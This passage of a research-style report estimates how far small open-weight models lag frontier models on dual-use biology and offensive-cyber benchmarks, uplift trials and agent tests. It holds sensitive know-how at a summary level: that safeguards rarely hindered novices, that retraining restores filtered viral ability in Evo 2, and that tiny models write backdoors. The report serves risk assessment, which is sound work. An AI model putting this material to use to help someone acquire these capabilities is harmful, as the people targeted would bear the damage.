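On WMDP-Bio, CWM got 21.9 percent of the questions wrong and gpt-oss-120b got 13.7 percent wrong, so the small model made 1.6 times as many errors. For the VCT, assuming six statements per question, the formula above converts the scores into error rates of about 21 and 14 percent per statement, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio hardly changes with five or eight statements. So a small model that made 1.5 to 1.6 times as many errors, per question on WMDP-Bio and per statement on the VCT, would show roughly the gaps that Meta measured.

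Meta's own tests allow a more direct check. Meta worked with outside experts to write questions about laboratory workflows for organisms that resemble dangerous ones but are less harmful. Two hundred of the questions have a single right answer and 100 have several. CWM trailed gpt-oss-120b by 7.0 points on the single-answer questions (69.5 against 76.5) and by 13.5 on those with several answers (28.7 against 42.2), so the gap nearly doubled even though the subject was the same. The two sets contain different questions, and the margins of error on the smaller one are 8 to 9 points, but the result is about what the formula predicts.

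Strong models also bunch together near the top of an easy test, which hides differences between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can no longer learn anything about new models from many of the tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Three of Meta's four models scored between 83 and 87 percent on WMDP-Bio, but between 26 and 41 percent on the VCT. WMDP-Bio is therefore a poor measure of how far a small model lags on hard questions, even if the VCT exaggerates the gap.

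WCB would be the best test for an effect of size, because its questions draw on the rarest knowledge and a model can't find the answer by eliminating options. Meta didn't use it, and there appears to be no published WCB score for a small model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the New York company published in November 2026 with its first open-weight model, includes results for large models.

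Reflection ran 13 open-weight models on WCB, nearly all of them far too large for a gaming graphics card. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, scored 37.5 percent. Beam, with 501 billion, scored 37.9 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 38.2 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro is five times the size of GLM-5.3 but scored less than a point higher. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 47.9 percent, almost 10 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. That jump may reflect its size or its training, and one model is not enough to tell which.

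Size mattered even less in the two tests of practical virology. GLM-5.2 led on the VCT with 56.4 percent, against 50.5 for Kimi K3, which has more than three times as many parameters. On the HPCT, Beam came first with 61.0 and Kimi K3 was a point behind. These results fit evidence from recall experiments that the largest models have already stored most moderately well-known facts, and that most of their remaining errors come from failing to retrieve them. Size may matter more between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, where models have much less room to store facts.

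### The frontier and the large open-weight models

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the full VCT, while the virologists averaged 22.1 percent. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent, higher than every expert who had taken the test and every other model SecureBio had tried.

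SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026) has the most recent figures. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on the VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on a revised version of the test that is harder to answer through shortcuts. Frontier models have gained about 17 points on the VCT in 19 months.

Progress on WCB has been much less regular. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, while three older OpenAI models scored higher on the questions they did not refuse: GPT-5.2 (56.2 percent), GPT-5.4 (57.2 percent) and GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2 percent). GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the VCT and HPCT but scored lower on WCB and the MBCT. Li's tests of obscure facts likewise showed almost no improvement over time among models of the same size, so WCB may depend more on stored facts and the VCT more on reasoning.

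By the autumn of 2026, all 13 large open-weight models in Reflection's tests beat the expert reference on the HPCT, scoring between 48.3 and 61.0 percent. MBCT scores ranged from 43.2 to 59.3, with Kimi K3 highest and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max second at 59.0. Beam scored 37.9 on WCB, well over twice the average for PhD-level biologists.

Beam is a large model with 501.3 billion parameters, although it uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, fewer than CWM. At 4 bits, the parameters take up about 251 gigabytes, or the memory of eight RTX 5090 cards. Few people can therefore run Beam at home, even though anyone can download it.

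The most widely reported finding about open-weight models and biology concerns GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI judged it to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. This roughly agrees with the assessment by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. But GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters and needs the memory of 12 gaming cards even at 4 bits, so SaferAI's result is an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier and isn't evidence that a model on a home computer can do as well.

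### The lags in biology

Measuring the lag requires frontier and open-weight scores on the same questions. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent in April 2026 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent in June, but these scores don't show that GLM-5.2 was ahead, because the two models took different tests. GLM-5.2 answered 107 text questions from the revised VCT, while GPT-5.5 answered the original 322, most of which need an image.

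Four comparisons are close enough to be useful.

| Test | Level to match | Best open-weight result | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | o3, April 2025 (about 44) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 (40.7) | About 4 months |
| MBCT | GPT-5.5, April 2026 (56.2) | Kimi K3, by September 2026 (59.3) | Less than 6 months |
| HPCT | GPT-5.5, April 2026 (64.7) | Beam, November 2026 (61.0) | More than 7 months |
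| WCB | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (56.2) | Kimi K3, tested by November 2026 (47.9) | About 11 months or more |

The VCT figure is the least precise. It relies on a statement in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that o3 did twice as well as virologists on the text questions, which puts o3 at about 44 percent. gpt-oss-120b scored 3 points lower, well within its margin of error of 8 points. OpenAI made both models, so the lag shows how soon the company chose to publish a model close to its best rather than how long a competitor needed to catch up.

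On the HPCT, the gap is about four questions out of 100. Reflection used a July 2026 release of the test, which came out three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in early November, was not among the 13 models Reflection tested and may already have closed the gap.

WCB shows the longest lag, and this result needs the most caution. Kimi K3 scored 8 points below GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December. The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months, or six on its stricter definition, and Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index when it came out. If the WCB result is right, the rarest biological knowledge is taking roughly twice as long as general ability to reach downloadable models, even when models of any size are counted.

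The gap may not be quite so large, because the models' answers were graded differently. Reflection used the majority verdict of three open-weight models to grade the WCB answers, and all three were also among the models being tested. SecureBio graded GPT-5.2's answers itself, and if its grading was more lenient, that would widen the gap. GPT-5.2 also refused to answer some of the questions, which complicates the comparison.

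### What refusals do to the scores

Testers have two ways to treat a refusal. They can count it as a wrong answer, which gives the raw score, or leave it out and divide by the number of questions answered. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, then:

raw score = (1 − r) × a

If a model that refuses some questions had answered them all, its score would lie between its raw score, if it got every refused question wrong, and its raw score plus the percentage it refused, if it got them all right. GPT-5.2 refused about 16 percent of WCB and scored 56.2 on the rest, so its raw score was about 47 and it would have scored between about 47 and 63 with no refusals. Kimi K3's 47.9 is near the bottom of that range. On raw scores, Kimi K3 had caught up with GPT-5.2 by September 2026 at the latest, a lag of nine months or less.

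The comparison with GPT-5.5 is safer because SecureBio tested a version without the outer filter that blocks biology questions, and that version refused only 4.9 percent of WCB questions. Even if every refusal counts as an error, it scores at least 50.6, which is still higher than Kimi K3's score seven months later. The open-weight lag on WCB is therefore at least seven months, assuming that the two graders were about equally strict and that no untested open-weight model had matched GPT-5.5 sooner.

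A corrected score can be almost meaningless when a model refuses many questions. Claude Opus 4 has the highest corrected score on the HPCT in SecureBio's April report, but it refused more than 90 percent of the test, so its score is based on only a few questions. GPT-5.4, which also scored higher than GPT-5.5, refused 35 percent. The questions a model answers may also be easier than the ones it refuses. Partly for these reasons, the table above uses GPT-5.5 as the level to match. If GPT-5.4 really knows more about human pathogens, the HPCT lag is longer than the table shows.

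Open-weight models have less of this problem because most of them refuse less. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious models refused almost all of the dangerous questions, while every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Reflection later ran the same prompts with different graders and found three that refused more than 60 percent: Muse Glimmer (77.1), Beam (64.6) and gpt-oss-120b (61.3). Leaving out refusals raised Beam's WCB score slightly, from 37.9 to 39.8 percent, and moved it from eighth place to sixth.

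bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) has a small example of how misleading a raw comparison can be. A molecular biologist asked several models to research a technique for preparing clinical samples and graded their reports. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both at their maximum effort, got 85 percent and Claude Opus 5 got 75. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Counted as a zero, that refusal would put one of the strongest models in the world behind every open-weight model in the comparison. It was only one question, with one grader, and the models could search the web, so the scores themselves don't mean much.

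Closed models refuse more, so raw scores usually make the open-weight lag look shorter than it is. Raw scores are still the right measure of the help an ordinary user can get today. A frontier model with its safeguards switched off is a better measure of how long an ability stays behind a company's safeguards. SecureBio had access to such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the four versions it tested, with and without safeguards, all scored between about 59 and 62 percent on the VCT once refusals were left out. Leaving out refusals therefore seems to correct well for the effect of safeguards, at least on that test.

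### The missing small-model lag

These results aren't enough to work out how far small models lag in virology. CWM's 23.8 percent is the only VCT score available for a model of its size, and it is weak evidence about the small models of late 2026, which are far better in general and include several that reason at length. Since June 2026, SecureBio has published a Bio Capabilities Index that combines its biology tests using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Adding a few models with 8 to 40 billion parameters to that index would do much to settle the question.

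Until then, the plausible range is very wide. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b came close to o3 on the VCT. It is 3.7 times as large as a 32-billion-parameter model. If VCT performance improves like general ability, where the size needed for a given quality halves about every three and a half months, a 32-billion-parameter model would take between six and seven months to match gpt-oss-120b. Small models would then have reached that level by early 2026, within a year of o3. If it improves like recall of obscure facts, the size difference amounts to 9 points, and closing that gap at 0.13 points a month would take almost six years.

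The two coding models in Meta's comparison scored only 2 points apart on the VCT despite a 15-fold difference in size, which suggests that practical virology is closer to the fast end of that range. WCB looks closer to the slow end, because large open-weight models are furthest behind on it and the frontier has not advanced steadily. A small model may therefore become good at troubleshooting common virology methods long before it knows what only a few specialists know.

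## Whether biology knowledge becomes practical help

A model that answers virology questions as well as an expert doesn't necessarily make its user as capable as one. The relevant measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, such as a search engine. Researchers have measured a large uplift for novices on computer-based biology tasks, but little in laboratory work. A lag in test scores may therefore be a fair guide to when small models can help with computer-based tasks, but a poor guide to when they can help in the laboratory.

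### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from one task to the next. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and knew some Python, worked on longer problems that involved programming. Each typically did one task under one condition, and they had 13 hours for the longest tasks.

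The main models on offer were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. With them, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87):

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

An accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18 percent, so the novices gave about three and a half times as many right answers.

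| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA design (part of ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), on which the novices scored 25.3 percent and the experts 32.5 percent. The best model alone scored 49.2 percent, so these novices would have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged. Most of them tried to check the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they trusted the models too little.

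A novice who copied the answers of CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, would score 31.2 on the HPCT and 32.7 on the MBCT. The HPCT score is three times what novices managed with the internet alone, and the MBCT score is higher than novices reached with frontier models. The comparison is loose because the novices may not have answered the same questions as CWM. Even so, a small model could probably already provide much of the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured on question tests.

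Two weaknesses of the study are that only ten people produced the results on the question tests and that everyone knew whether they were using a model. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6 percent of participants with models showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

### Novices at a laboratory bench

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves techniques like those virologists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone got safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no scientific instruction. The virus and the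 other materials were harmless, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was completing the middle three. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five people without them (6.6 percent) did this, and the difference was not statistically significant.

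There was no significant difference on any single task in the full group either. The closest was growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of those steps. They afterwards added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated from it that models raise the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

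The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. With so few people finishing, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the main outcome, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

### How both results can hold

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies. The interval for the laboratory trial's main outcome has an upper limit of 2.62, well below the three-and-a-half-fold gain in the computer-based study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, likewise concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

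A model's output can itself be the answer to a computer task, but in a laboratory someone has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when the cells look unhealthy and work out what went wrong. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

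Poor lab technique was only part of the problem. The DNA task also required participants to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often. In Zhang's study, by contrast, DNA design showed the largest gain. The participants there could program, so they may have been better able to test a model's suggestions and catch wrong ones before relying on them.

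Neither study provides direct evidence about small models. Participants in both relied mainly on closed frontier models from mid-2025, whose sizes the developers have not published. In early 2026, small models reached the general ability of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the laboratory trial. The trial may therefore be a better guide to how much small models help novices now than to how much current frontier models do. It would still overestimate the help from small models, since they recall fewer facts than the models Hong's participants used.

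We can't calculate how far small models lag behind frontier models in helping people do laboratory work, because the only large trial found no clear effect even from frontier models. Frontier models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so they may now have a clear effect that no one has measured.

### Agents in place of novices

The novices in these studies had to pass questions and answers back and forth. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it search the web, run programs and act on the results, so a person has less to do. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, getting a DNA order past suppliers' safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot to join DNA pieces. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python, tried the same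 tasks without AI help.

| | DNA design | Screening | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Both open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored at least twice as high as the experts on every task. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and is far too big for a gaming card. Qwen3.5 has both a 27-billion-parameter version and a 397-billion-parameter version, and the results don't specify which one Liu and colleagues ran. They more likely ran the large one, so the result isn't good evidence about small models.

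How far open-weight models lagged depended on the task. On DNA design, the two open-weight models from early 2026 did not come close to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The lag was therefore at least eight months, unless an untested open-weight model had caught up. On the screening task, both open-weight models scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.

The experts' scores probably understate their ability. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool rather than by writing a program, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. More broadly, *Same Biology, Different Scores* notes that agent tests mix biological knowledge with skill at using tools. A small model that codes well could score highly while knowing much less biology than its score suggests. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly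 tasks* concludes that AI is making some technical steps accessible to more people but can't yet carry out the whole process.

The other agent test looks at how well agents use specialised biological models, which work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the shapes that proteins fold into. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that complex work with these tools is widely thought to require deep expertise, and that agents may lower this barrier. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on nine tasks from a protein-design project. Seven of them refused every task, and all seven were closed models. The table shows results on four of the tasks for the two best closed models and all four open-weight ones.

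| | Planning | Key facts about the protein | Running the design tool | Ranking the designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 48% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 55% | 76% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 89% | 0% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | 53% | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43% | 17% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| Human experts | 55% | | 86% | 70% |

The smallest of the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, scored best on planning and facts but worst on running the design tool. A lack of biology knowledge clearly did not cause that low score. This counts against the idea that missing facts are the main cause of the delay in practical help, at least for models above 100 billion parameters.

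Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before they had done any work. When Cai and colleagues excluded those runs, both models scored over 95 percent on running the design tool, higher than the experts. Better training or a simple instruction to continue might fix early stopping faster than a developer could add knowledge.

Success at single steps doesn't amount to a finished project. Cai and colleagues estimate the chance of completing all eight practical steps by multiplying the rates of perfect scores:

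P(whole project) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on four of the steps in every attempt. Its rates of perfect scores on the other four were 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.027, or about one project in 37. Every other model had at least one step on which it never got a perfect score in ten attempts, so its estimate is zero. A perfect score is a strict standard, and newer models may do much better. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other frontier models on ABLE, but the model refused too often for a firm conclusion.

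### Looking facts up

A model that hasn't stored a fact may be able to find it. The strongest evidence for this comes from Long-Form Virology, the one set of tasks in Zhang's study where models didn't help. Every participant received the central scientific paper on the problem. People without models scored 58.2 percent and people with them scored 53.4 percent, not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models didn't help because participants had to read the paper rather than search for the information. They also report that a section of the participants' instructions was missing and that the models refused some requests, either of which could have affected the result.

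Searching is harder when the right document isn't provided. The novices without models could search the internet but scored only 5.1 percent on the VCT. Even the virologists, who could also search, averaged 22 percent.

The same difficulty arises with agents. All the models in ABLE could search the web for key facts about the protein, but gpt-oss-120b beat the others on that task while hardly using its tools. Cai and colleagues think it may have been reciting from its training data. Searching did help DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight model, keep up in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), where it averaged only 3 to 5 points below specially trained versions of gpt-oss that performed about as well as o3.

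Reading also uses up memory on a home computer. Epoch AI estimates that three 5,000-word papers would take up roughly half of an RTX 5090's memory. A small model can work through papers one at a time, but it then has to select which details to keep. Lookup should therefore work best for a fact in one known place, and worst when the answer depends on comparing many sources or was never published.

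### Small models made for biology

Dangerous biological capabilities can come from specialised models as well as general chatbots, and some of these specialised models are small and open. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which its developers trained on DNA sequences, takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, less than half the memory of an RTX 5090. The small-model lag is zero for a model like this, because its developers published it and its capabilities didn't first have to spread from a closed frontier model.

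To limit what Evo 2 could do with viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, its developers left those viruses' sequences out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and found that further training restored part of the missing ability. One test compares the model's predictions about the effects of mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements, and a score of 1 means the two rank the mutations identically. Further training raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, which closed much of the gap with an unfiltered model but is still weak. The recovered ability carried over well to closely related viruses, but poorly or not at all to more distant ones.

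*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a case study by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how much skill it takes to retrain a model on viral sequences. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated an earlier experiment of this kind in a weekend with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The retrained model got better at predicting the viral sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on sequences it had not seen was smaller and not statistically significant.

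Righetti and colleagues judge the danger from this model to be low, because other public models already do better at some of the relevant tasks. Their experiment also had no comparison group and used training code that someone else had published. But the main help came from a coding agent, and programming is one of the abilities in which small models lag least. If a small model can do the same engineering, the lag that matters is the one in coding agents, even if the small model knows little biology. Nobody appears to have tried this with a small model, but much larger open-weight models had trouble in ABLE, which suggests that the small models of 2025 would have struggled.

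Data may be a bigger obstacle than coding or computing power. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, cost about $1 million in 2021 and could now cost as little as $50,000. The protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to collect. An agent can gather published data, but even a more capable one won't supply the results of experiments that no one has done.

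### What developers' tests can rule out

Most of what the public knows about AI and biological risk comes from tests that developers choose and report. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the practices of eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Question-and-answer tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on nearly all the public question-and-answer tests except the VCT.

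The companies' other evaluations were hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold for concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, so the threshold was 125 percent, which no one could reach if scores can't exceed 100 percent. Anthropic did not state the maximum score.

Sceptics who doubt that language models add much risk object that the tests don't cover physical skill gained through practice and hardly cover access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg accept both points but think sceptics may exaggerate them. Virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as a much greater obstacle than other obstacles, and quite a few people already have access to laboratories.

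Hong's later trial partly supports each side. More than half of the group without AI models managed to grow cells, which is supposed to require skill that people learn from a mentor. But assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the experts Hong and colleagues consulted had expected.

Ho and Berg say question tests can still help rule out risk, because a model that does badly on them probably adds little danger, though a high score is ambiguous. They thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4 because its scores were too high to rule out serious help to amateurs.

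The same reasoning is no longer reassuring about small models. CWM matches typical experts on practical virology questions, so its scores can't rule out that it could help. Poor results on agent tests might rule that out, but only if the testers had worked hard to get the model's best performance. Kimi K2 scored 48 percent on running ABLE's design tool when runs that stopped early were counted and 96 percent when they were excluded, so a careless test could have wrongly ruled out a capable model. Specialised biological models often aren't tested at all. Righetti and colleagues cite an Epoch AI count in which fewer than 2.5 percent of releases came with a biosecurity evaluation.

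### Hands, equipment and materials

How much a small model's weaknesses matter depends on what else its user lacks. A simple way to see this is to treat success in a laboratory as three stages that all have to go right:

P(success) = P(sound plan) × P(carrying it out) × P(getting what it requires)

Suppose a small model produces a sound plan 60 percent of the time and a frontier model 90 percent, and materials are no obstacle. A novice with a 10 percent chance of carrying out a sound plan would succeed 6 percent of the time with the small model and 9 percent with the frontier model. For a trained biologist with an 80 percent chance, the figures would be 48 and 72 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a better model helps skilled people more in absolute terms. SecureBio's virologists similarly thought GPT-5.5's cautious, high-level answers would do little for novices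 but might help experienced people. However, both human studies tested only novices.

Model size should matter most for the first stage, mainly for recalling rare facts and noticing errors in a plan. It should matter less for reading a document the user supplies or writing a short program. When a specialised model makes the biological predictions, their quality depends on that model and its data, and the chatbot only has to operate it correctly.

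Success at lab work depends mainly on the person doing it, but automation can turn some of the work into programming. In three experiments, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, sent it photographs and passed back error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly all three times. Large open-weight models already score well on a simulated version of this task, and because the task is mostly coding, small models may not be far behind.

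Someone still has to own the robot and load it with the right materials, and no model of any size supplies either. Hong and colleagues found low completion rates even though they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, so their results don't reflect the difficulty of acquiring these.

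## Hacking with models that run on one computer

A model needs a person to carry out laboratory work, but it can type hacking commands itself, and the target's response usually shows whether they worked. Test scores are therefore a better guide to practical help in hacking than in biology. In 2026, small models complete short, well-defined hacking tasks on practice targets almost every time. They usually fail when their first approach doesn't work and they have to find another.

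### Capture-the-flag challenges

Many of the measurements come from capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles for people learning computer security. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate flaw in a program, file or website. Solving the challenge means recovering the flag.

This format suits small models. A program can check the flag at once, so it is clear whether an attempt succeeded. A short challenge leaves few opportunities for mistakes and produces little text, so the record of the work takes up little memory. Real systems suit them less, because an attacker can't be sure there is a flaw to find.

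In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, Nordio and Lotto (2026) tested two of Google's smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, on challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. The models have about 2 and 4 billion effective parameters. With parameters stored at 4 bits each, both models needed less than 6 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Nordio and Lotto ran each model up to five times on every challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any run succeeded.

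If a model had the same chance p of solving every challenge on every attempt, its success rate after k attempts would be:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table compares this prediction with the results.

| Attempts | E2B, predicted | E2B, measured | E4B, predicted | E4B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 14% | | 25% |
| 2 | 26% | 20% | 44% | 31% |
| 3 | 36% | 22% | 58% | 35% |
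| 5 | 53% | 25% | 76% | 41% |

Retrying helped much less than the formula predicts, probably because each model solves some challenges on most attempts and others on almost none. Running a weak model repeatedly therefore doesn't make it perform like a strong one. The scores may still be somewhat too low, since an average attempt used only about 2,500 tokens. Nordio and Lotto suspect that the models stopped too soon because they had the option to report that they were stuck.

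Studies in this field often count the best of several attempts. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026), for example, ran each model three times on 12 practice cases in which an ordinary user tries to gain full control of a machine, and counted a case as solved if any of the three runs succeeded. That is reasonable for an attacker who can retry without being noticed, but it overstates the chances of one who gets a single attempt.

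Cybench is much harder than picoCTF. It has 40 challenges from past professional-level competitions, and developers often use it to test frontier models. Meta gave CWM, its 32-billion-parameter coding model, ten attempts at each challenge with no intermediate hints. CWM solved 10 of the 40 (25 percent). The three larger open-weight models in the comparison scored between 17 and 27 percent. Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters, solved seven challenges, and gpt-oss-120b solved none of those classed as hard.

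Each challenge is worth 2.5 points, so none of the larger models beat CWM by more than one challenge. But on Meta's virology test, CWM came last, 17 points behind gpt-oss-120b. This fits the idea that limited storage holds small models back less in hacking than in biology, although 40 challenges are too few to detect a modest effect of model size.

### Scripted help

Small models are far better at scripted help than at adaptive planning. Scripted help means doing something the user has already specified, such as writing a familiar kind of program, filling in a command or explaining an error message. Adaptive planning means deciding what to try and changing course based on the results.

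Even a tiny model can write short programs of this kind. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters on writing two programs an intruder might want after a break-in. One lists a computer's folders, and the other is a backdoor, which gives the intruder continued access. Each model wrote both programs in Python and in Lua, a less widely used language. A model succeeded at a task if at least one of five attempts worked.

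In the most favourable set-up, the request spelled out the procedure as well as the goal, so the model only had to turn the researchers' plan into code. There, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B succeeded 100 percent of the time on both tasks in Python. In Lua, it scored 100 percent on the folder task and 99.2 percent on the backdoor. How the researchers framed the task mattered more than how they worded the prompt, and larger models did not always do better. Hortea and colleagues still consider these models too demanding to run inside most malware.

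Writing a correct command for an existing security tool is hard because every tool has its own options and one wrong letter can make a command fail. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,000 plain-English requests covering 1,642 tools. An answer counted as exactly right only if the tool and every option matched the reference command. Depending on the condition, models got only the request, the request with a list of 20 tools that included the right one, or the request with both that list and the tools' documentation.

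| Model | Parameters | Request only | With list of tools | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 20.9% | 27.7% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 18.9% | 24.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 24.0% | 30.9% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 33.0% | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 41.3% | 52.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Not published | 61.7% | | |

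The large models had a clear advantage without documentation, but when the models were given documentation, Qwen3 8B scored higher than GLM-5.2, which has more than 90 times as many parameters. Small models recall the options of little-used programs poorly because such facts are rarely repeated, but a user can largely make up for this by supplying the manuals.

The third condition made looking things up easier than it would be in practice, because the right manual was always among the 20. The first condition was too strict, since a model that chose a different but equally suitable tool got no credit. The small models in the table also date from 2025. Even so, the jump from about 24 to 82 percent for Qwen3 32B is much too large for these details to explain. Ungrammatical requests with missing words lowered an average score that gives partial credit by only about 3 points, and by 1 point when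 the model had the documentation.

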